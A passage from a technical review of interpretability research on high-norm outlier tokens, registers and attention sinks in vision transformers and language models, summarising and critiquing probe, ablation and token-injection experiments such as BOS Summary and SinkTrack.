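| DINOv2-g | 50.0 | 68.3 | 45.5 | 7.6 |
| OpenCLIP-B | 59.2 | 69.5 | 6.8 | 8.2 |
| DeiT3-M | 69.2 | 79.0 | 7.5 | 7.1 |
| DINOv2-S | 55.6 | 57.0 | 28.1 | 19.2 |
| Swin-S | 74.1 | 76.2 | 19.4 | 13.4 |
| PVT-b2 | 69.3 | 63.5 | 37.8 | 100.0 |

The finding that outliers hold global information also held in OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-M, which both have fewer than 300 million parameters. Size alone therefore does not determine whether a model has outliers, although it seems to matter within the DINOv2 family. DINOv2-S has no clear outliers, so the 2 per cent of its patches with the highest norms are ordinary patches, and classifying images from them is hardly more accurate than from the rest.

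The loss of position information is much less general. It is large in DINOv2-g, but in OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-M even normal patches give little information about where they are. Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute the difference to DINOv2's training, which includes predicting the content of hidden patches. In all three models, the outliers were clearly worse than normal patches for reconstructing pixels.

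The perfect position score in PVT-b2 probably arises because the token with the largest norm is always in the same place. The model's final grid has only 49 positions, so the top 2 per cent amounts to about one token per image. If that token's position never changes, a probe can predict it every time without using any information in the token. Baxevanakis and colleagues instead attribute the score to the model's convolutions, which preserve spatial information. Counting where these tokens occur would settle the question.

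They also found bright spots in DINOv2-L's attention maps that did not correspond to high patch norms. As in language models, a token can draw a lot of attention without having an unusually large hidden state.

In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) propose a rival interpretation, that outliers are "texture sinks", which carry information about texture and background. They broke the tokens' states into simpler features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each state with a few active units. A language model then labelled each feature from the patches that activated it most. The choice of model also limits this evidence, because in layer 8 of DINOv2-S, which they studied, the top 2.37 per cent of patches by norm are not true outliers. The labels also describe what is visible in a patch, and a background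 patch looks like background even if its token holds a summary of the whole image.

### Global information without high norms

Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, argue that high norms are a late symptom of a more basic problem. They measured the cosine similarity between each patch token and the classification token, then checked whether the most similar patch lay inside the box around the labelled object:

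| Model | High norms | Most similar patch inside the box |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet (a convolutional network) | No | 68.4% |
| Vision transformer | Yes | 42.7% |
| Vision transformer with registers | No | 41.5% |
| DINO | No | 45.3% |
| OpenCLIP | Yes | 39.8% |
| OpenCLIP with registers | No | 37.6% |

Registers removed the high norms, but the patch most similar to the classification token still tended to lie in the background. The original DINO model had nearly the same problem without any high norms. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels, the score stayed between about 42 and 44 per cent from the start of training, whereas the outliers in DINOv2-g appeared only after a third of training.

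Shi and colleagues call the cause "lazy aggregation". Image-level labels do not specify which patches should represent the object. Background patches are plentiful, and attention can carry information about the object to any of them, so the model can satisfy the training objective by spreading class information over the background. On this account, the model does this because it is an easy way to predict the right label, not because it needs extra storage.

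Limiting attention to small windows in every layer of a smaller model supported this explanation. The share of images whose most similar patch lay inside the box rose from 50.1 to 59.8 per cent, though classification accuracy fell from 72.3 to 63.9 per cent. The explanation also fits Darcet and colleagues' observation that masked autoencoders, which learn only by reconstructing hidden patches and have no image-level objective, showed no such artefacts.

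However, cosine similarity is weaker evidence about content than a probe. A background patch could resemble the classification token because both contain the same constant vector in every image. Shi and colleagues show that something unusual remains in background patches even with registers, but measuring how much of it is information about the image would require class probes on those patches.

### Copying from the classification token

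In *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026) looked for the source of the global information. They selected background patches that received more attention from the classification token in the last layer than any patch showing an object did. In DINOv2-L, these patches had an average norm of 523, compared with about 54 for other background patches.

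The order of events in that model suggests that the patches copy the classification token. They attend heavily to it around layers 13 to 15, with a peak attention weight of 0.40, before their norms rise sharply around layer 17. The classification token then starts to attend heavily to them around layers 18 to 20.

A simplified model shows why repeated copying would make a patch resemble the classification token. Let hᵢ be the state of patch i, h_C the state of the classification token, and a the attention weights. With no feed-forward blocks, normalisation or value matrices, one layer computes

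hᵢ′ = hᵢ + aᵢC h_C + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ hⱼ

h_C′ = 2h_C

The second line assumes that the classification token keeps its direction. If every patch gives it a weight of at least ε, the largest difference between a patch and the classification token grows by a factor of at most 2 − ε per layer, while the classification token itself doubles. Relative to the classification token's length, the difference is multiplied by at most 1 − ε/2 per layer. With ε = 0.4, three layers reduce it to at most 51 per cent of its starting value. As Ma and colleagues acknowledge, this does not explain why only certain patches are affected or why their norms grow so large.

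To test the cause directly, they capped the attention that patches could give the classification token in every layer and redistributed the excess in proportion among the other tokens. The table gives the average norm of the selected patches:

| Highest weight allowed | DINOv2-L | DINOv2-g | OpenCLIP-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 523 | 478 | 109 |
| 0.3 | 354 | 308 | 106 |
| 0.2 | 289 | 229 | 102 |
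| 0.1 | 173 | 119 | 97 |
| 0 | 124 | 53 | 89 |

Completely blocking patches from reading the classification token cut the norms of outlier patches by 76 per cent in DINOv2-L and 89 per cent in DINOv2-g, while the norms of other patches fell much less. Reading from this token is therefore a major cause of the high norms in DINOv2. In OpenCLIP the norms fell by only 18 per cent, so most of their size must have another cause. Blocking still raised OpenCLIP's segmentation score on one benchmark from 33.4 to 40.5, which suggests that copying from the classification token harms local information even where it contributes little to the norms.

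This changes the interpretation by Darcet and colleagues, who described outlier patches as aggregating information from the whole image. Much of that information may be a copy of what the classification token has already gathered. Baxevanakis and colleagues found similar evidence for registers. In three DINOv2 models, adding registers to a classifier that already used the classification token and the average patch changed its accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. A direct test would repeat the aircraft probe on outlier patches while blocking the flow of information to them from the classification token. If accuracy fell to the level of normal patches, that would show that the outlier patches had copied their content from the classification token.

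The classification token should summarise the image and patch tokens should describe small parts of it, but both pass through the same weights, which makes the copying easier to understand. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, gave the classification token its own normalisation throughout the network and its own query, key and value matrices in the first third. This raised DINOv2-L's segmentation score on ADE20k from 45.7 to 47.3 without registers and from 45.6 to 47.5 with them. Registers alone made almost no difference to this score, unlike in the experiments of Darcet and colleagues, so outliers can account for only part of the damage to local features.

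Ma and colleagues did not train a model from scratch with the route blocked, but CaiT, which Marouani and colleagues trained for comparison, comes close. CaiT adds the classification token only after the patches have passed through the main layers, so the patches can never copy it. Adding a learned attention bias meant to prevent high-norm patches still raised CaiT's ADE20k score from 43.5 to 45.3 and its object detection score from 43.1 to 46.8. If copying were the only source of outliers, CaiT should have had none for the bias to prevent. These scores are indirect evidence, because the bias could help in other ways. Measuring the patch norms in such a model, and probing any outliers for the image's class, would show whether patches also store global information without copying the classification token.

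## Does a vision model use what its registers hold?

A probe can identify the type of an aircraft from a register or an outlier patch in DINOv2, but the model may not use that information. Attention brings information about the image into a register whether or not later layers need it, and training is unlikely to remove information that does no harm. Replacing the content with its average can test whether the model needs it, as with sinks in language models.

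### Fixing registers at their averages

Sun, Chen and colleagues first ran a limited version of this test on CLIP ViT-L, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with captions. In the layer where massive activations first appear, they overwrote the two largest activations and left all other channels unchanged, as they had in the Llama 2 models. Setting the two activations to zero significantly reduced ImageNet accuracy, while setting them to their average values made almost no difference, as in those models.

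Their test on registers covered every channel. After every layer, they replaced each register's complete state with its average over 10,000 ImageNet images. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in per cent for DINOv2 models with four registers and for masked autoencoders, which have one token that works as a register when the classifier reads only the patches:

| Model | Original | Registers fixed at averages |
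|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, small | 81.9 | 81.7 |
| DINOv2, base | 84.8 | 85.0 |
| DINOv2, large | 86.3 | 86.2 |
| DINOv2, giant | 87.0 | 87.0 |
| Masked autoencoder, base | 82.6 | 82.6 |
| Masked autoencoder, large | 85.5 | 85.5 |
| Masked autoencoder, huge | 86.7 | 86.7 |

Sun, Chen and colleagues conclude that registers act as learned biases. If a register's state is always r̄, its key W_K N(r̄) and value W_V N(r̄), where N is the normalisation, are the same for every image. The register therefore works in the same way as the constant key and value that they added to each head of GPT-2.

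ImageNet accuracy is a narrow measure, though, because the classification token also holds class information. In *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) added two tasks that depend on patches: segmentation and matching points between two images. They tested DINOv2 with registers and its successor DINOv3, overwriting the registers after every block with one of four substitutes. The table shows results for the small versions. Accuracy and segmentation scores are in per cent, and patch similarity is the cosine similarity between the final patch states and those of the unmodified model.

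| Registers | DINOv2 accuracy | DINOv2 segmentation | DINOv2 patch similarity | DINOv3 accuracy | DINOv3 segmentation | DINOv3 patch similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 67.3 | 71.3 | 1.000 | 62.0 | 78.5 | 1.000 |
| Zeros | 48.4 | 61.7 | 0.605 | 25.4 | 47.6 | 0.584 |
| Averages | 67.0 | 71.6 | 0.959 | 62.1 | 78.6 | 0.999 |
| Noise with matching mean and variance | 67.0 | 71.5 | 0.955 | 62.0 | 78.6 | 0.998 |
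| Registers from other images | 67.8 | 71.2 | 0.952 | 62.0 | 78.6 | 0.998 |

The last row is the most informative because registers from other images hold real information about the wrong pictures, yet the models did as well with them as with their own. Point matching also stayed within one percentage point of the original for every substitute except zeros, and the larger "base" versions showed the same pattern.

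To check their method, Parodi and colleagues replaced the classification token with its average. Accuracy fell to 0.1 per cent, the level expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. This is a weak check because the classifier takes that token as its input, so it received the same vector for every image.

If the patch vectors have equal length, the small DINOv2 model's cosine similarity of 0.952 means that they differ by √(2 × 0.048) = 0.31 of that length. Its later layers therefore respond to what is in the registers, but the response hardly affects these tasks. The same calculation for DINOv3 gives only 0.06.

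Having registers still changes how the rest of the network works. Parodi and colleagues found that zeroing the classification token lowered segmentation performance by 37.1 points in a DINOv2 model without registers and by 0.7 points in one with registers. The patches in the model with registers apparently don't depend on the classification token. The two models were trained separately, so other differences between them may contribute to the gap.

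### An apparent conflict over averages

Varma and colleagues obtained a very different result with the same small DINOv2 model. Replacing one register with a mean reduced similarity to the original representations by only about 0.01, but replacing a second reduced it by about 0.50. They suggest that the model can spare one register but not two. Yet when Parodi and colleagues replaced all four registers with means, patch similarity fell by only 0.041.

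The order of replacement might explain the sudden drop. When Parodi and colleagues zeroed the registers one at a time, zeroing the second disturbed attention at least twice as much as zeroing any other. If Varma and colleagues replaced the registers in order, the drop may have come from replacing the second register rather than from the number replaced. That would not explain why replacing all four did so little damage in the other experiment. The two groups may have computed their means differently, since Parodi and colleagues used a separate average for each layer.

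Varma and colleagues also used their sparse autoencoder to remove features from the registers. Removing the five most active features reduced similarity by 48.17 per cent, but removing the five least active reduced it by almost as much, 47.05 per cent. They infer that registers stabilise the computation in a way that doesn't depend on the image.

The autoencoder's error could produce the same pattern. Its reconstructions of register states had a cosine similarity of only about 0.63 with the originals, and the intervention feeds a reconstruction back into the model. Distorting a register may cause most of the damage, much as zeroing one does, regardless of which five features are removed.

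### Moving outliers to a blank token

If the model needs only a constant, it should be possible to remove the outliers from a finished model and put a constant in their place. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, by Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, reports such an experiment. They began by tracing the outliers to particular neurons, the hidden units of a feed-forward block. Neuron n adds the vector

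aₙ(p) wₙ

to the residual stream of patch p, where wₙ is a fixed vector and aₙ(p) is the neuron's activation at that patch.

In a version of OpenCLIP with 12 layers, the outliers appeared straight after the feed-forward block of layer 6. Fewer than ten of that block's neurons were consistently very active at outlier patches. Jiang and colleagues then searched for such neurons automatically:

1. Run the model on many images and mark every patch whose norm exceeds a threshold, which was 75 for OpenCLIP.
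2. For each neuron in the layers leading up to the outliers, average its activation over the marked patches.
3. Keep the neurons with the highest averages.

They kept ten of these "register neurons" in OpenCLIP and 45 in DINOv2-L. To move an outlier, they took each register neuron's highest activation in the image, assigned it to a patch of their choice, and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The chosen patch then had a high norm and drew attention from the classification token, while the former outliers became ordinary patches. Giving random neurons the same high activations did not have this effect.

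Turning a patch into an outlier also wipes out its local content. CLIP can mistake an object for something else if a misleading word is written on it, and such attacks succeeded on 50.5 per cent of test images. When Jiang and colleagues moved the outliers onto the patches with the writing, the success rate fell to 7.5 per cent. Painting over the writing instead reduced it to 7.6 per cent.

The target can also be a blank token outside the image, which starts as a vector of zeros. Jiang and colleagues call it a test-time register, because the model never saw it in training. They compared this with erasing the outliers by setting the register neurons to zero. The table gives OpenCLIP's zero-shot ImageNet accuracy, which the model achieves by matching images to class names without training on the task:

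| Intervention in OpenCLIP | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 71.3% |
| Outliers moved to a blank token | 71.3% |
| Outliers erased | 55.6% |
| Outliers erased, constant key and value added | 71.3% |

Erasing the outliers lowered accuracy by 15.7 points, or 22 per cent of the original. For the last row, Jiang and colleagues averaged the blank token's key and value over 1,000 images in each head, then added these two vectors to the head's attention without further training. The vectors are the same for every image, and the model no longer has an outlier in which to store anything. Accuracy recovered completely, so the outliers' contribution to this task was a constant. The experiment covers only one model and one task.

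### Why a readable token can still act as a constant

A blank token nevertheless ends up with detailed information about the image. Jiang and colleagues trained probes to predict the ImageNet class from different tokens of DINOv2-L:

| Token | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Classification token | 85.6% |
| Outlier patch | 84.5% |
| Blank token | 84.5% |
| Register in the model trained with registers | 83.1% |
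| Central patch | 73.3% |

The blank token did as well as an outlier patch, although it started empty and was not used in training. The information is therefore found in whichever token has the high activations. A likely reason is that these activations change what the token attends to, so it gathers global information as the outliers did.

The gap between what a probe can decode and what the model uses is unusually clear in the fourth row. In the large DINOv2 model, a probe on one register reaches 83.1 per cent, but performance fell by only 0.1 points when Sun, Chen and colleagues erased that kind of information from all four registers.

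An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose one entry of a register is always 100, while another is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A head computes its value as 0.02 times the first entry plus 0.01 times the second:

| | Cat | Dog | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First entry | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Second entry | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Value | 2.01 | 1.99 | 2.00 |

A probe can identify the animal every time from the second entry alone. The head's value, however, is almost the same for both animals. Replacing the register with its average removes all the information the probe used but changes the value by only half a per cent.

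Redundancy can make the registers' contribution look smaller than it is. If the classification token has already gathered the class from the patches, the registers hold a second copy, and erasing that copy has little effect even if some heads read it.

Jiang and colleagues also asked whether one token could replace four trained registers. They built a single artificial register by taking, for each channel, the value furthest from zero among the four. They then compared what it added to the other tokens through attention with what the original four added. The cosine similarity was 0.834, which suggested to them that registers may mainly serve to hold large activations.

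A similarity of 0.834 means that the shared direction accounts for about 70 per cent of the squared length (0.834² = 0.696), leaving about 30 per cent unmatched. The unmatched part may not be information about the image, because four registers can supply four different constants, and combining their largest values may not reproduce the sum of what they add. The part that matches may not be constant either, because the artificial register takes its values from the registers of the same image. The experiment shows that the four registers overlap heavily in what they do, but it doesn't show whether their content matters.

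Replacing registers with their averages shows more directly whether a vision model uses what they hold, but only for the tasks researchers measured. Drexlin and colleagues found that registers add information about an image's average colour that its patches lack. A model might use that information in ways that don't affect classification, segmentation or point matching. Parodi and colleagues also leave open whether register content matters for generating images or after further training.

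### Norm sinks and information-bearing registers

Registers can divide these roles between them, as the earlier probes on image generators suggested. The models in *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* turn noise into an image step by step, working directly on pixels. Without registers, their patches did not become outliers. The paper attributes this to the training objective, which scores the prediction for every patch, so every patch has to keep its local content. In the models with registers, some registers developed very high norms.

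In the fifth of 12 blocks, probe accuracy was about 2 per cent for the registers with the highest norms, which the paper calls norm sinks, and about 40 or 90 per cent for others. The informative registers also attended to recognisable parts of the picture, such as a bird, its beak or the jungle behind it, while the attention of the norm sinks had no such pattern.

The 90 per cent figure may come partly from the class label rather than the picture, because standard generators of this type receive the desired class as an input. The figure is also higher than the 86.0 per cent that Darcet and colleagues obtained from DINOv2-g's classification token. The contrast between registers would still be real, since all of them had access to the same label.

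Results on image quality hint that the informative registers do useful work. The measure here is FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, so lower is better. These scores come from the smallest model after 120 passes through the training data:

| Registers | Blocks with registers | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11.1 |
| 32 | All 12 | 11.9 |
| 32 | Last 8 | 6.45 |
| 16 | Last 8 | 6.80 |
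| 4 | Last 8 | 8.37 |

Registers that were present from the first block did not help, and many of them held little semantic information after the fifth block. If the model needed only a constant, registers should have helped even when present from the start, and going from 4 to 32 should have made less difference. This evidence is indirect because each row is a separately trained model, and changing where registers are added or how many there are could affect training in other ways. Replacing the best model's registers with their averages would test whether it uses their content.

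### Registers as a channel between images

An architecture can also make registers carry information by leaving it few other routes. *VGGT-Ω* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that takes several images of a scene and estimates the depth at every pixel and the position of each camera. The model needs to compare the images, since one photograph gives little information about where another camera stood.

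Each image has its patch tokens, a camera token and 16 registers. Attention within each image alternates with attention across all images. In a quarter of the layers that connect images, only the registers take part, in three steps:

1. Within each image, the registers collect information from the patches.
2. The registers of all images attend to one another.
3. Within each image, the patches read the updated registers.

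With full attention across images in all of those layers, the error in the position of 3D points was 0.071. Restricting this attention to registers in a quarter of the layers raised the error to 0.073 and saved about 23 per cent of the computation in the main network. This shows that registers can replace some full attention with little loss of accuracy, but the layers that kept full attention could have carried most of the information.

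A more extreme version used only registers in every layer that connects images. It processed 1,000 images in 11.7 seconds, compared with 240.2 seconds for the default model. Accuracy fell, but only to the level of the original VGGT, the previous version of the model. If the registers had held the same content for every scene, the patches of one image could have received no information from the other images. Information about camera positions could also pass between images through a small network at the end that combines their camera tokens, but the patches that determine depth could get information from other images only through the registers.

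The registers in this design pass all four tests for stored state. Their content depends on the images and comes from other tokens, the patches depend on it when registers are the only link between images, and each round of attention can revise it. But they pass because the architecture gives them a specific role. In DINOv2, patches can attend directly to each other and to the classification token, so the same information can reach them by many routes.

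Other models can use these registers too. Wang and colleagues gave them to OpenVLA-OFT, a model that controls a robot from images and instructions, without changing VGGT-Ω. The average success rate in simulated tasks rose from 97.1 to 98.5 per cent, roughly halving the failures. Ruling out a benefit from the extra tokens alone would require a control with constant tokens.

They also trained VGGT-Ω to match its registers to descriptions of videos. On 100 new videos, a small added network using only the registers picked the right description 76.8 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for guessing, so the registers must have held information about the scene. Since this training changed the whole model, the result is better evidence of what registers can hold than of what they held before.

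In *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) took features from test-time registers in frozen image models and gave them to a separate generator. FID improved slightly, from 20.5 to 20.1. This suggests that the features are useful to another system, but not that the original image model uses them.

### Visual sinks passed to language models

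In a vision-language model, a second model uses the image encoder's output. The encoder turns a picture into patch tokens, a small connector converts them into the language model's input format, and the language model uses them to answer questions about the picture. If the encoder produces outlier patches, they reach the language model along with the others.

Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *To Sink or Not to Sink*, followed these tokens through LLaVA-7B. In the encoder, three to five patches per image typically had norms above 100, while most had norms below 60. Each of these "visual sinks" received 1.13 per cent of the language model's attention on average, compared with 0.15 per cent for an ordinary visual token. The language model also formed its own sinks, which had large values in different channels.

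Luo and colleagues tested what the visual sinks held by passing visual tokens through the language model and recording which words it predicted from each. They blocked attention to these tokens so that the tokens could not exchange information. Across 300 pictures of cats, the sinks mostly produced words related to cats, and ordinary tokens did so much less often. The language model can therefore turn a sink's content into words using its own weights, without the extra training a probe needs.

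They then tested whether answers depend on this content, using 600 pairs of images and questions. With only the sinks as visual input, the model did well on questions about simple images as a whole. On questions about details of complex images, it did better without the sinks. A constant would carry no information about a particular picture, so the first result is good evidence that the model uses what the sinks hold, provided it could not have guessed the answers from the questions alone.

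Moving the sinks to the front of the visual tokens, where the causal mask lets all other visual tokens attend to them, changed little in four other models. Their average scores on a set of general benchmarks rose by 0.02 to 0.42 points, and their scores on mathematical questions about images rose by 0.4 to 1.8 points.

Work by Kang and colleagues (2025) suggests the opposite. In their experiments, masking visual sinks had little effect, and redirecting the attention those sinks received to other tokens improved results. Luo and colleagues reply that this work identified sinks by the language model's own sink channels, and so may have mixed sinks from the image encoder with sinks that form inside the language model. Sinks of the latter kind could well be empty even if those from the encoder are not.

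That reply doesn't apply to an experiment by Jiang and colleagues on LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, a related model. They moved the image encoder's outliers to a blank token and withheld that token from the language model, which therefore received only ordinary patches. Its average score on eight benchmarks was 46.2 both before and after the change. So a language model may be able to answer from visual sinks alone, yet do just as well without them when the remaining patches contain the same information.

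## Can a sink be made to carry context through a whole generation?

An image encoder can store information about a picture in its sinks, but the causal mask prevents the first token of a text from holding anything about the prompt. In 2026, three research groups tried to put such information there in trained language models. Later tokens already attend to the first one, so content placed there might remain available throughout a long answer. These attempts also test what a sink does by default. If a model already uses its sink to carry information, it should take up new content easily, but if the sink works as a constant, new content should disturb it.

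### One changed row in the attention mask

BOS Summary, the method of Zhu and colleagues, changes the mask for one token in one layer, and only while the model processes the prompt:

1. Below the chosen layer, the model runs as usual, and BOS has the same state for every prompt.
2. In the chosen layer, BOS may attend to the whole prompt. Each head's output for BOS changes from v₀, its own value, to Σⱼ a₀ⱼ vⱼ, a weighted average over all prompt tokens.
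3. The layer adds this output to BOS's residual stream. In every higher layer, the key and value of BOS now depend on the prompt.
4. The model caches these keys and values and generates its answer under the normal mask. Each new token can attend to the enriched BOS.

In models without a BOS token, such as Qwen, the method uses whichever token comes first. The model writes the summary only once, so the summary can't include anything the model generates later.

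Zhu and colleagues compared the method with chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step before it answers. They used the same prompt in both conditions. The table gives average accuracy over four benchmarks, with standard deviations from three runs. (For one of the text benchmarks, the score measures word overlap with the correct answer.)

| Model | Input | Chain of thought | With BOS Summary | Difference |
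|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Images and text | 72.62 ± 1.54 | 74.27 ± 1.03 | +1.65 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Images and text | 77.26 ± 1.18 | 78.62 ± 0.74 | +1.36 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Images and text | 66.96 ± 1.42 | 68.25 ± 1.08 | +1.29 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Images and text | 72.69 ± 1.36 | 73.88 ± 0.89 | +1.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Text | 56.20 ± 1.51 | 60.86 ± 1.60 | +4.66 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Text | 68.03 ± 1.61 | 70.78 ± 1.14 | +2.75 |

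In all four tests with images, the ranges overlap. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the difference of 1.65 points has a standard error of about 1.1, so that result alone would not be convincing. But all six differences are positive, and the one for Llama is fairly large.

Tuning may account for part of the gain. Zhu and colleagues chose the best layer for each model and benchmark using a tenth of the questions, while chain-of-thought prompting had nothing to tune. Their results for another method, ZeroTuning, show that such comparisons can be unreliable. ZeroTuning multiplies the attention to the first token by a tuned factor, and the options included a factor of 1, which changes nothing. Yet with Qwen3-VL-8B it scored 59.15 on M3CoT, a test of multi-step reasoning about images, compared with 65.92 for plain chain of thought. This unexplained loss of 6.77 points is about three times the 2.16 points that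 BOS Summary gained on the same test.

ZeroTuning adjusts attention to the first token without adding any information to that token. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it averaged 73.98, only 0.29 points below BOS Summary, which does add information.

The benefit was also missing on some tests where a lasting summary of the prompt should help. In POPE, models are asked whether a given object is in a picture, to catch those that invent objects. BOS Summary raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy by 0.10 points and lowered Gemma 3 12B's by 0.41. On MMBench, a general test of image understanding, Qwen2.5-VL-7B did better with ZeroTuning than with BOS Summary. On QuAC, a set of conversational questions about a passage, both text models scored highest when they answered directly, without reasoning steps or BOS Summary. For Llama the scores were 51.60 and 48.73.

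### Does the model use the summary?

The enriched BOS holds information about the prompt. Zhu and colleagues took 500 questions with images and tried to match each BOS state to the average state of the other tokens in its prompt. At the best layer, they matched 68 per cent of the states correctly in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 97 per cent in Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 0.2 per cent expected from guessing. With the edit, BOS therefore passes the tests of variation and outside information, but this matching, like a probe, doesn't show that later tokens use that information.

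The edit also made BOS a weaker sink. Its share of attention fell in every model tested, by 2 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B and by 52 in Qwen3-VL-8B. Most of the attention it lost went to image tokens in the Gemma models, and to the question and instructions in Qwen3-VL-8B. This fits the explanation that training adapts a head's queries to a constant key, so they match it less well once the key depends on the prompt. A token that carries context therefore seems to work less well as a sink, at least in models that never trained with the edit.

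Answers may improve because later tokens read the summary, or because those tokens attend less to BOS and more to the prompt itself. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't separate these two effects. The gains don't follow the size of the attention shift, since Llama had the smallest shift and the largest gain.

The edit could also improve how the model processes the prompt before generation begins. In the image tests, the picture comes before the question, so the causal mask normally prevents image tokens from depending on the question. Above the edited layer, however, image tokens can attend to a BOS state that already includes information from the question. The improvement might come from better processing of the image rather than from anything BOS carries through the answer.

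Swapping summaries between prompts would help distinguish these possibilities. If BOS received the summary of a different prompt, its key would still vary and its attention would probably still fall, but its content would be wrong, so any remaining gain could not come from the content. Hiding the enriched BOS first from the prompt tokens and then from the generated tokens would show which tokens benefit from it.

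Varying the layer where the edit is made is another way to check whether the summary causes the gain. Zhu and colleagues found accuracy nearly flat over much of the network's depth and take this as a sign that the method is robust. But if the summary causes the gain, accuracy should fall back towards the unmodified level for edits near the end of the network. An edit in the last layer can't affect any other token, because no attention block follows it, and an edit shortly before that leaves few layers in which other tokens can use the summary.

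Training with the edit gave more consistent results. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned three models on two reading and reasoning tests, with and without BOS Summary. The models trained with it scored higher in all six comparisons, by 0.7 to 3.1 points, though each comparison used a single run. A model may learn to use a summary at BOS even if it doesn't by default.

### Injecting features into the first token

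In *SINKTRACK*, Liu, Chen and Wang (2026) pursued the same aim with a stronger intervention. They first replaced the cached value vector of BOS with an average of the image or prompt features, but this made the model produce meaningless output.

The collapse, like the damage from zeroing massive activations, doesn't show that the original value held information about the prompt. A head that gives BOS most of its attention would add the unsuitable vector to nearly every token at almost full strength.

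They then blended the average into BOS's hidden state, which worked better. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on M3CoT was 43.83 per cent without injection, 51.02 per cent with injection in every layer and 60.04 per cent with injection in every fifth layer.

In the final method, SinkTrack, BOS attends to the context features instead of itself in every fifth layer, while all other tokens follow the normal mask. Liu and colleagues describe this as letting BOS select relevant information. But in their first version, BOS could not select anything because it had only one vector to attend to, the average of all features. Selection became possible when they supplied each token's features separately, which also helped on longer dialogues.

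SinkTrack's headline result is on M3CoT, where Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 44.11 per cent with chain-of-thought prompting to 66.94 per cent with SinkTrack. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same comparison, chain-of-thought prompting scored 62.99 per cent and SinkTrack 62.68 per cent. The SinkTrack scores in the two papers are fairly close, but the baselines differ by almost 19 points. One possible reason is that the scoring program in the original test could not read many of the baseline answers. In that test, the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored only 20.69 per cent with chain of thought, well below its 33.43 per cent for direct answers.

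SinkTrack's gain on text also depends on the baseline. It raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on SQuAD2.0, a reading test with some unanswerable questions, by 21.6 points compared with chain of thought, but by only 1.1 points compared with direct answers.

Unlike Zhu and colleagues, Liu and colleagues found that attention to BOS hardly changed after the injection. In Llama 3.1 8B, BOS still received 58 per cent of the attention after 1,024 generated tokens, about fourteen times as much as any other token. The two findings may be compatible, because BOS Summary reduced attention by only 2 points in that model. Liu and colleagues cite a change in the size of BOS's value vectors as evidence that it had absorbed information, but a constant injection could also change their size. Swapping in features from a different prompt would be a better test here too.

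Even if the model uses the injected content, one vector per layer can hold only limited information. Liu and colleagues list this as a weakness and suspect it explains the smaller gains on long dialogues.

### A useful direction that is the same for every input

A third method is based on the idea that the sink already carries something useful. In *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026) studied models that process video, audio and text together. They describe the sink's value vector as a shared bias that gives every token's output a common direction, and argue that the sink's keys and values carry meaningful structure.

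As part of their evidence, Yoo and colleagues switched off single heads in Qwen2.5-Omni. Removing a head that gave the sink 76 per cent of its attention improved accuracy by 1.36 points, while removing another that gave it 78 per cent lowered accuracy by 3.91 points. They correctly conclude that a head with heavy sink attention is not necessarily redundant. But removing a head also removes what it reads from all other tokens, so the result is weak evidence about the value of the sink itself.

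Setting the largest entry of the sink's key to zero almost eliminated attention to the sink and lowered accuracy from 54.14 to 48.62 per cent on DailyOmni, a set of questions about videos with sound. The model needs the sink to have a key that attracts attention, but a constant key can do this equally well.

Yoo and colleagues let sink tokens attend to the whole input by lifting their causal mask from the layer where the sink first appears to the second-last layer. The heads' outputs for those tokens stayed nearly identical, and accuracy rose by only 0.09 to 0.25 points. So the sink incorporated very little of the input even when it had access to all of it.

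The BOS state in BOS Summary, by contrast, became specific to each prompt. Timing may explain the difference. Once a token has massive activations, normalisation shrinks everything else in its state, so new information barely changes its keys and values. An edit before the massive activations appear may prevent them from forming.

The main part of their method, OutRo, strengthens the sink's direction at the other tokens. For a head output o and the average sink value v, it computes

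o′ = o + γg (o · v / ‖v‖²) v

and then rescales o′ to the original length of o. The constant γ sets the strength. The gate g is zero when o points away from v and close to 1 when the two are clearly aligned.

To check whether the direction matters, Yoo and colleagues replaced v with other vectors. The table gives accuracy in per cent for Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, averaged over five runs:

| Direction | OmniBench | AVUT | AVHBench | DailyOmni |
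|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rotation | 40.19 | 60.23 | 64.39 | 55.03 |
| Sink value | 40.90 | 61.11 | 64.78 | 55.77 |
| Value of a random video token | 36.38 | 56.52 | 61.04 | 46.59 |
| Value of a random text token | 36.59 | 53.42 | 61.75 | 44.49 |
| Mean direction of the head | 22.50 | 26.18 | 55.22 | 25.98 |

The gains from the sink direction are about as large as the variation between runs, but the losses from the other directions are much larger, so the sink's value vector points in a special direction.

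However, this experiment left the causal mask in place, so the sink in Qwen2.5-Omni, at index 2, could not attend to later tokens. If the tests used Qwen's usual chat template, that token is part of the fixed opening, and its value vector was the same for every video and question. The evidence therefore supports the view that the sink provides a useful constant direction, which is what "shared bias" normally means.

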